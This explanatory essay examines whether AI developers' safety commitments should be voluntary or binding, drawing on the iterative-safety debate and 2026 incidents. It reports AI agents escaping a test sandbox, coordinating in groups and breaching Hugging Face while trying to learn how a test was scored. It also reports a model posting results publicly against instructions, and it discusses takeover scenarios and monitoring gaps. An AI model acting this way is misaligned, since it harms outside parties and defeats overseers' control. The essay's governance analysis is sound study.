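# Voluntary or binding commitments under an iterative view of AI safety

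## The iterative view of AI safety and the companies' own commitments

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, and each generation can do things the last could not. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused, and some may be dangerous no matter who uses them. A common view among developers, the iterative view, is that they can make AI safe by building and deploying it in steps, and by detecting and correcting failures before the next step. Several of these companies have also published promises to add protections or halt once a model reaches a stated level of capability. At first nobody outside the companies could enforce these promises. People now disagree about whether anyone should be able to, and legislators have begun to write laws on the subject.

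### Learning by release

OpenAI set out its version of the iterative view in its March 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task as well as a person. It used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

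Changing the forecast of how AGI will arrive also changes the approach to safety. If AGI comes all at once, nothing released earlier resembles it much, so developers can only practice by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to deserve. If progress is continuous, today's system is a somewhat weaker version of tomorrow's, and developers can learn about the next one from how it fails in real use. Users also find misuses that testers never thought of, and society gets time to adjust. OpenAI therefore concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

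OpenAI hedged this considerably. It called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, and it counted an irrecoverable loss of human thriving among the possible outcomes. It also foresaw models whose risks would outweigh their benefits, which it might test only in closed settings or offer only to trusted users. So holding back is part of the iterative view, at least in this version. But the statement sets no fixed point at which holding back becomes obligatory. For that, OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, a separate document that is designed to be revised.

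Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected within days to the 2025 statement's account of GPT-2. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 and at first withheld it for fear of misuse. The statement attributed that caution to an expectation of a sudden leap. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, replied that no part of the decision rested on such an expectation. He said OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment, because it released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one.

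Brundage worried more about how the company might use the story. If GPT-2 counts as an embarrassment, the company would have to justify holding a model back, but not releasing it. He saw a burden of proof under which one needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

That point would stand even if he were wrong about the history. Testing often cannot show that a model's risk is either low or high, and learning by steps does not by itself tell a developer what to do then. A developer that releases because nobody has shown danger and one that waits because nobody has shown safety can both sincerely say they are iterating. The charge seems only partly fair to OpenAI's whole statement, which also said that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. OpenAI's chief executive has since moved further towards Brundage's position.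 In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. He also promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence comes in. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model, but it is a statement of intent, and the company decides when there is enough evidence.

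Nolan also reported a doubt about the premise of continuity. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ little from one another. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little.

### The first critical try

The best-known opposing position comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment here means, at a minimum, that a powerful system does not turn on the people who run it. The critical try is the first time anyone operates an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, where a failure of alignment would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky granted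 that weaker systems provide many kinds of information beforehand. But engineers normally reach hard goals by failing many times and learning from each failure, which would be impossible after a failure that killed everyone.

Some readers took Yudkowsky to mean that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, accused him of sliding between that claim and the more modest one. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) rejected the reading and explained himself through cases from engineering and war. One concerns the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it in person, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect the battery. It overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which the lander needed to receive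 a correction, and they never regained contact.

Yudkowsky thinks the problem with AI is that any theory of how to survive a system able to kill you has to come from experiments on systems that can't. A capable system can tell which situation it is in and may behave differently. He compares this to watching how someone handles ten dollars, which does not tell you whether to trust them with a billion.

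In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) placed the critical try at the first moment when an AI, or a set of AIs, could disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people depend on the AI choosing not to do this, rather than being unable to. They may not know when that moment arrives. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by first working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. Whether this is possible with AI needs a separate argument. Carlsmith also thought it possible that no single AI would ever reach such a position, and that this outcome was worth working for.

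The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both accept that some learning happens before the first critical try, but they differ over whether it is enough. Several participants in the online discussion of *Irretrievability* reached the same conclusion, though one objected that historical analogies cannot settle how much of that learning would carry over to AI. The difference still matters for promises to stop. On the iterative view, developers who miss a stop can usually fix the mistake in the next version, whereas on the first-critical-try view there is at least one stop they must not miss, and they may not recognize it at the time.

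### Promises with a condition

A stopping rule is a condition fixed in advance under which training, internal use or release must halt. The companies usually state it as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The paper's main example is a model that could guide a novice towards a weapon of mass destruction.

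The threshold is the capability or risk level that triggers the promise. In the example, the novice is a malicious person who has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, and this promise requires two. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Filters alone would not be enough, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot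 provide both safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it.

It is hard to find out whether a model has crossed such a line, because the direct experiment would have novices make weapons. Researchers can use laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in instead, but these take time and money. In 2024 developers mostly used cheaper tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, so the developer is left in the grey zone. Some commitments therefore trigger early, when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near.

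A company's safety framework is the published document that contains its if-then commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks have always differed. In the versions that the Carnegie Endowment paper compared, OpenAI graded risks from "low" to "critical" and committed not to deploy a model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards, and not to continue developing one that scored above "high". Anthropic paired rising thresholds with rising levels of protection, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Google DeepMind listed thresholds and safeguards but left how to match them to be decided case by case. The companies have since revised these frameworks, and Anthropic's 2026 revision was among the most disputed.

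A framework may also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax a commitment if competitors do not keep a similar one. A typical clause would free the company once a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building more capable models. The commitment then depends on competitors' behaviour as well as on the company's own model.

### Four powers

The choice between voluntary and binding commitments covers four powers: to write the threshold, to judge whether a model has crossed it, to order a stop, and to revise the rule. Events in 2026 show OpenAI holding all four. The company had written a "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability into its own framework. In August it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet that threshold, and it judged the evidence itself.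 It also ordered the stop, pausing one kind of training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It began revising the rules after models under test had escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

More stops followed in September, when OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and withheld a finished one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users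 what it had done. By the company's account, the training pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so voluntary commitments can have substance. But OpenAI also decided when each stop would end, and nobody else could have ordered it to stop.

A commitment is voluntary when the developer holds all four powers, and binding when an outside body holds at least the power to penalise a breach or to order a stop. Many arrangements fall between the two. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and others propose giving the power to judge to outside auditors with secure access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". If those auditors can only report, the other three powers stay with the developer.

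A law can require a company to keep its safety commitments while leaving their content voluntary. Northgate, an imaginary developer, publishes a commitment about a test in which novices use its model to attempt a harmless stand-in for weapon-making. If they succeed more than 10 percent of the time, Northgate will not release the model until its filters have withstood a month of attacks. The law obliges Northgate to keep whatever commitment it has published, and a regulator can fine it for a breach. The novices succeed 14 percent of the time. Northgate raises the threshold to 20 percent, publishes the new text, and releases the model the next day. The regulator cannot fine Northgate because the release complies with the revised commitment.

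Southmere, also imaginary, has the reverse arrangement. A panel of outside scientists wrote its threshold, only the panel can change it, and an independent laboratory runs the test. The result is again 14 percent, and the laboratory publishes it. Southmere's board reads the report, decides that a delay would hurt the company in the market, and releases the model. Nobody can fine the company or stop it. Outsiders held three of the four powers, but they lacked the power to enforce the threshold, which was the one that mattered in this case. It is hard to say which of the two firms made the more serious promise.

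OpenAI's record suggests that an iterative view of AI safety does not determine who a company thinks should hold these powers, because OpenAI's answer changed while its strategy of iterative deployment did not. In 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems and proposed an international authority that could inspect and restrict them. The 2025 statement listed voluntary commitments among the company's contributions, as something to keep "even before new laws are in place". By 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was calling for shared standards under which no developer passes successive capability thresholds without demonstrating sufficient safeguards, though it did not say who would judge the demonstration or order a stop. That same year, Altman described iterative deployment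 as a long-held strategy.

The iterative view is a claim about how people learn to make AI safe, while the choice between voluntary and binding commitments concerns who should write the threshold, judge the model, order a stop and revise the rule. Someone who accepts the iterative view could leave these decisions to the developers, because they see failures first. They could also want someone else to have the power to order a stop, because the people who see a failure may have reasons to carry on. Either conclusion needs a further premise beyond the iterative view.

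## What learning from failure requires

When a model does something it should not, someone has to detect the failure and recognise that it is serious. The developer then has to stop the work that caused it, repair the fault and resume. On the iterative view, developers can repeat these steps with every generation of models and end up with a safer system each time.

Learning from failure works only if people survive the failure and notice it in time to act. The evidence must be clear enough to convince whoever can order a stop, and the stop must come before the harm is irreversible. The lesson must also reach other developers, because several companies are building similar systems and any of them could repeat a mistake that another has already fixed.

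### How delay multiplies harm

Whether a stop comes in time depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a fault in a model causes harm that doubles every 10 days, perhaps because each computer it compromises helps to compromise others. The developer takes 20 days to detect the fault, 15 more to confirm that it is real, and 5 to decide what to do. When the developer stops the model on day 40, the harm has doubled four times, to 16 times its original size.

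Now suppose the developer hesitates for another 30 days, for instance because a competitor is about to release a rival model. By day 70 the harm has doubled seven times and grown 128-fold. If it becomes irreversible at 100-fold, which happens around day 66, the developer can no longer reverse it but could have done so without the delay.

Harm that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in *T* days. A day spent on detection adds as much to *T* as a day spent on deciding, so better monitoring can make up for some indecision. If detection had taken 10 days instead of 20, the hesitant developer would have stopped in time, on day 60, when the harm had grown 64-fold.

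Delay matters far less when the harm per day is constant, as it might be if a chatbot gave bad medical advice to a fixed number of users. Call the original harm in the first example one unit, and suppose harm now accumulates at 0.4 units a day. The total reaches 16 units by day 40, as before. Another 30 days of hesitation raises it only to 28 units, and it does not reach 100 until day 250.

Even when harm keeps doubling, hesitation does not always change the outcome. If the harm doubled every 5 days, it would have grown 256-fold by day 40, too late even for the prompt developer. If it doubled every 20 days, it would have grown only about 11-fold by day 70, so even the hesitant developer would act in time. With these delays, hesitation changes the outcome only when the doubling time is between about 6 and 10.5 days. A developer in the middle of an incident may not know the doubling time, and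 so may not know whether it can wait another month.

### Surviving the failure

A quick response is no help if the failure kills the people who would respond. Carlsmith's analysis of "first critical tries" separates the cases in which AI might cause such a failure from those in which people could still recover.

He began by making the phrase less dramatic. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water gets only one try, because they couldn't learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. A critical try becomes alarming when failure is reasonably likely, and even then people can learn from lesser failures, for example by catching an AI trying and failing to take over.

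Carlsmith then distinguished four situations in which AI could disempower everyone. A single system might be able to do it alone, or a set of systems might be able to do it by coordinating. In the other two, many systems might seek power without coordinating and together overwhelm people, either quickly or over a long period.

People may be able to deal with one AI system going wrong and recover before another does six months later. But if many go wrong within days, perhaps because a war gives them all the same opportunity, there may be no time to correct anything. Carlsmith was less hopeful about preventing a group of AIs from having the power to take over than about preventing any single AI from having it, because people would probably need some powerful AIs to keep others in check, and those AIs might join the others.

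On this analysis, whether advanced AI meets the first condition of the iterative view depends partly on the later steps of the loop, because small failures stay survivable for longer if people correct them quickly. One reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed a broader definition, on which a try is critical if people are unlikely to stop a process once it goes badly, whether because they cannot or because they will not. By that standard, a developer's hesitation could make a failure critical.

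Carlsmith also noted that safety often depends on a claim that an AI cannot do something, rather than on its good behaviour. Anyone who relies on such a claim to avoid disaster is making a critical try with respect to that claim.

### Evidence clear enough to act on

In biology, the failure that developers most want to avoid is an attack with a weapon that a model helped to make. They cannot wait to learn from such an attack, so they test what their models can do. Anthropic's tests have left the company in the grey zone, where a developer cannot show whether a model's risk is low or high.

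In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, which supporters of voluntary commitments can count as a success. Its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy nine months later, it acknowledged that it still could not make a strong case that the risk was high (Anthropic, 2026). It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

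Confirmation took 15 days in the timing example, but here nine months were not enough. A late result is still useful if it is alarming, because if last year's model can help a novice make a weapon, this year's probably can too. A reassuring result about last year's model is much weaker evidence about this year's, so slow studies can rarely show that the newest model is safe.

Ambiguous evidence need not prevent action. Anthropic added the safeguards without waiting for an answer, at what it called reasonable cost to the company. It was harder to persuade other developers and governments to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince them, but its own uncertainty weakened its case.

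How clear the evidence must be seems to depend on how disruptive the response is and who must agree to it. An unnecessary halt to training is far more disruptive than an unnecessary filter, which mostly annoys some customers. When the evidence for a halt is ambiguous, a developer can always find a respectable reason to wait for the next study.

### A pause that worked

OpenAI's handling of a long-running model in 2026 comes close to the loop that the iterative view describes. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model's first internal use, which was limited and monitored. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside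 the limits that OpenAI had set. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it also posted them on a public website.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed such failures. The company noticed them while the model was in use and paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep to its instructions over longer tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions, because each action can look acceptable by itself.

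When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It did not say how long the pause had lasted.

This is good evidence that the loop can work, although all of it comes from OpenAI. The company learned from the failure with little harm because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. But it could not undo everything. The model had published an improvement in an open contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. The improvement was harmless, but a dangerous result would have been just as hard to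 take back.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 20 July, the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that this was a separate incident. The loop worked much less well here.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in an isolated environment, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. For safety, it relied on the kind of claim Carlsmith had in mind, that the agents could not get out. But they escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

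Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its AI-assisted monitoring, and its staff contained it. When the company announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not yet know which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and concerned activity inside its own network. OpenAI began stopping the tests, made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, and then blocked the test altogether. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but they found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its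 systems by the time the two companies' teams connected.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected this failure, whereas descriptions of iterative deployment usually have the developer doing so. When the safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack, Hugging Face ran another model on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. It was an unusually capable victim, and a hospital might not have managed this. Speed mattered because the agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from a foothold on one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines.

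OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel to communicate with others, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders responsible for the later security response did not grasp the significance of this communication. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Hacking tests inevitably produce activity that looks like hacking, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss.

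On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. This time OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. By early the next day agents had reached the internet again. The company had nominally completed the whole loop, from detection to resumption, in three days. But it had treated the problem as a software security fault and had not understood what the agents' behaviour meant, so the repair left the more important failure in place.

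OpenAI began stopping the tests nearly eight weeks after the sighting in late May, about three weeks after the June alert, and eight days after the agents first compromised Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed among the main findings that the company did not know about the breach for a week.

The attack produced many signs that could have been detected. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Hugging Face's own analysis as reported by Fortune (2026). OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate has the benefit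 of hindsight, but it suggests that OpenAI could have closed much of the gap with tools it already had.

People survived this failure easily. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and the agents obtained only limited internal data. The harm was probably limited partly by the agents' aim. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored their answers, Forlini reported. Agents with a more destructive aim could have done far more damage with the same access. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

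The attack also bears on one of Carlsmith's proposed defences, keeping AI systems from coordinating. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents described the activity in their reasoning as unethical and took no part, but the rest carried on. The attack came nowhere near disempowering humanity, but it shows that a developer cannot assume its agents are working alone just because it told them to.

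### Repair, and passing on the lesson

OpenAI learned that the models were more likely to misbehave when a task seemed impossible and they had a lot of time to work on it. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The company now trains its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible.

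OpenAI also changed how it detects and responds to failures. It now requires monitoring whenever it gives its more capable models tools during testing or reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The monitoring detects failures sooner but adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

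OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the break-in and described the pause as acting on its commitment to slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough. It then cleared the halted research to resume one piece at a time.

The repair was incomplete. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it contained the incident, which led it to pause training that month. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its new defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. A critic could fairly point out that a model had reached the internet again within three months, though a defender could answer that this time the company stopped its most valuable work in response. Outside evaluators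 who had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems had not verified its fixes by late October.

By July, the lesson from the long-running model had not spread even throughout OpenAI. The company had built new safeguards for that model but left them off in the hacking tests because, it explained, it wanted to measure what the models could do. That was a reason to turn off safeguards that would distort the measurement, but a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm need not distort it, and OpenAI now requires one.

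After the break-in, OpenAI presented its findings at a security conference and published a technical report. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Other developers will need these findings soon, because OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities.

OpenAI also let investigators from METR and Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in late May and the company's response from 19 July onwards. The public depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows about why warnings did not lead to a stop.

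OpenAI could hardly have kept this failure secret, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before anyone outside OpenAI knew where it came from. Most of the long-running model's failures had no outside victim, and in such cases the developer decides whether its competitors hear of the mistake, unless a law requires a report.

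## The case for leaving commitments to the companies

OpenAI drew its 30-minute rule for serious alerts from the Hugging Face break-in, and it adopted the rule without asking anyone's permission. A legislature drafting rules for hacking tests that spring would hardly have thought of this one, and adding it later would have taken an amendment. People who want to leave if-then commitments to the companies have this kind of learning in mind. Their argument runs like this:

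1. Nobody yet knows which safeguards the most capable models need.
2. Rules that a government fixes now will therefore often be wrong.
3. The people who build and run the systems learn fastest what works.
4. A rule absorbs new lessons soonest when its author can revise it.
5. So, for now, companies should write and revise their own rules.

Anthropic (2024) made nearly the whole argument in a July letter about SB 1047, a California bill. The bill would have required safety protocols for models costing more than $100 million to train, and the state could have sued developers whose protocols fell short. Anthropic replied that the field was so young that best practices were still a matter of original research. It saw a substantial risk that the state would be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and pointed out that the agency the bill would create had never built such a model. It wrote that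 companies should be "free to iterate and learn".

### Rules written too early

Anthropic knew from experience how hard it was to identify the right safeguards. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, was no longer sure a year later that protecting model weights had been the best security priority. He worried that the great effort put into limiting how fast data could leave the company's network had drawn attention away from many duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. A law written in 2023 on the best advice available might well have required every developer to prioritize protecting model weights.

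Still, people can know some adequate safeguards without knowing the best ones. A crude legal duty to keep monitors running would have been right for OpenAI's hacking tests.

Ignorance can also be a reason to hold back development. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which first set out the idea of these policies, considered AI that could cause human extinction or automate AI research. Adequate protection might then require advances in basic science, and METR suggested that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely until they came. A defender of voluntary rules can answer that a pause presupposes knowing that the model is dangerous, which a developer in the grey zone does not know. This answer is fair for today's thresholds but weaker for higher ones. Anthropic left its upper safety levels, where a wrong guess would do the most harm, largely undefined because it could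 not yet say what they should require.

Early rules can be mistaken and still remain in place. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which a full review sometimes takes more than four or five years. The delays have held up clean energy projects that the law's drafters would presumably have welcomed. Anthropic had a similar concern about SB 1047, warning that prescriptive rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

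But at least one of the changes Anthropic wanted could have done harm. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and Anthropic asked for 15 days, arguing that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. If harm doubles every 10 days, it grows by about 23 percent in 72 hours and almost triples in 15 days.

The premise about early rules mainly counts against rules that prescribe methods. A law could name a danger and leave the methods to the companies. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published three months after the letter, suggested that regulators could list the threats each company's policy must address, under some standard of reasonableness. Karnofsky later favoured a regime inspired by drug approval, in which developers must argue that the risk is low but can choose how. But someone must judge the argument. Anthropic had objected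 to SB 1047's demand for "reasonable assurance" partly because inexperienced officials would define and enforce it.

Governments can revise their rules too. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's first policy, thought there would probably be a later chance to improve AI regulation. He expected that putting today's imperfect policies into law would make better laws easier to pass. California's legislators learned from SB 1047, which never became law. Their next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure instead of technical mandates, and Anthropic endorsed it. A modest version of the premise still holds, which is that governments should be slow to prescribe technical detail.

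### Who learns fastest, and what they do with it

Developers usually see a model's failures before anyone else. Hugging Face was an exception, and an outsider with access can also learn quickly, as the investigators from METR and Redwood Research did in six days at OpenAI. A developer knows its model, but whether the model helps someone build a weapon depends on facts about pathogens and attackers, which governments often know more about. Anthropic itself cited the federal government's expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity as a reason to prefer federal legislation.

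The people who know most about a model's risks may also have the most to lose by reporting them. In 2026, Karnofsky described facing this problem as Anthropic prepared for its next safety level, ASL-4, which would have required protections the company had no realistic way of building in time. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have had to slow down or pause alone. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. He favored removing the obligation, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so that staff could describe the risks honestly without triggering a pause.

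One could take the same testimony as a reason to give the judgement to someone who has nothing to lose from the answer. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI accepted much of the company's reasoning and thought that being open was better than leaving in place a promise it would not honour. But they also observed that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

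A company can revise its own rule quickly, at least in principle. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since September 2023, including in May 2026, three months after the third version. But the third version took a year after Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025. He would have liked less friction, though not none. Some friction is surely desirable, because a promise means little if the company can change it in an afternoon.

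The larger problem is that a company free to revise its rules when it learns something new can just as easily revise them under commercial pressure. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It formally dropped the commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allowed that the change may have had merit, in which case it shows the benefit of flexibility. But a company can publish the same revision with the same explanation whether it has learned something or given in to commercial pressure.

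Supporters of voluntary commitments rely on publicity to tell justified changes from backsliding. A company that backslides risks public anger and a government response if people are paying attention. METR wanted companies to avoid rushed or opaque changes and to give outsiders a chance to criticise any change. Anthropic's first policy required the board to approve changes and the company to publish them. Christiano thought in 2023 that this was much better than nothing, but that effective independent oversight would be better still.

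### What the ASL-3 standard produced

The best evidence for voluntary commitments is the safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard required the company to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Karnofsky believed that researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy, and that the company would not otherwise have made its models so hard to trick.

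Inventing a classifier was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit it into the systems that serve customers, keep it cheap to run, and update it as those systems changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests it had blocked and decided who could have an exemption. Others made sure outside platforms offering the models ran the same protections. Many of these people were busy with something else or had their own ideas about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a goal that leadership had publicly endorsed, and a named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, followed decisions that might affect that goal.

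The company also published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky noticed a useful side effect. When someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

His account is specific enough to be credible, although he helped to invent these policies and was defending his own revision of one. He was unsure whether such strong protection on a few topics had been worth the effort. The results on security were more mixed. Some employees thought ASL-3 required that even a sophisticated colleague with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, while others thought it did not cover such insiders, and an outside inspector would have had to ask which reading was correct.

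The pressure also depended on the goal being achievable. When Anthropic turned to ASL-4, the urgency disappeared. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that such policies work best when they set ambitious but achievable targets. ASL-3 is therefore good evidence that a voluntary commitment can make a company build a safeguard it is able to build, but weak evidence that the company would stop when it cannot build one.

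### How the practice spread

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its policy, and many did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, though no law required them to. Some developers later added classifiers against biological weapons. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with frameworks of this kind.

Governments did help. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 were among those with new frameworks when Wildeford reported from Paris in February 2025. The summit deadline put mild pressure on the companies, and it is hard to say how many of them would have written a framework without it.

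The number of frameworks is also weak evidence of their quality. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that a company could declare very weak practices, and that the public had no way to verify whether any developer, including Anthropic, was following its policy. The spread of frameworks does show that companies will adopt a practice before a law requires it, but not how much they will give up for it.

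### The powers that the argument leaves out

The first four premises concern what a rule should contain and how it should change. If they are true, they support rules that people can revise, written with a good deal of help from those who run the systems. They are much less useful for deciding who should judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, who should be able to order a stop, or whose consent a revision should need.

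Suppose scientists at Northgate, the imaginary developer whose novices succeeded 14 percent of the time when its threshold was 10 percent, find that the harmless stand-in was much easier than real weapon-making, so the result overstates the danger. Northgate ought to be able to change the test. If an outside panel has 14 days to approve the change, it takes effect two weeks late, which is a limited drawback. The panel could also let Northgate tighten its rule immediately and review only the changes that loosen it. Under that arrangement, OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have taken effect the same day.

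An outsider who has never worked with a model may also misread a test of it. That is a good reason to give outsiders access and time, but it does not mean the developer must have the final word. A person does not need to have written a threshold to halt a model that has crossed it.

In its 2024 letter, Anthropic wanted developers to write and revise their protocols freely, but it also wanted the state to be able to act against a developer that failed to publish or implement its protocol, or that lied about it, and to intervene when a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe did occur, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer was liable. Anthropic was therefore proposing binding commitments whose content the companies would decide. It wanted them to be binding because, it said, the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

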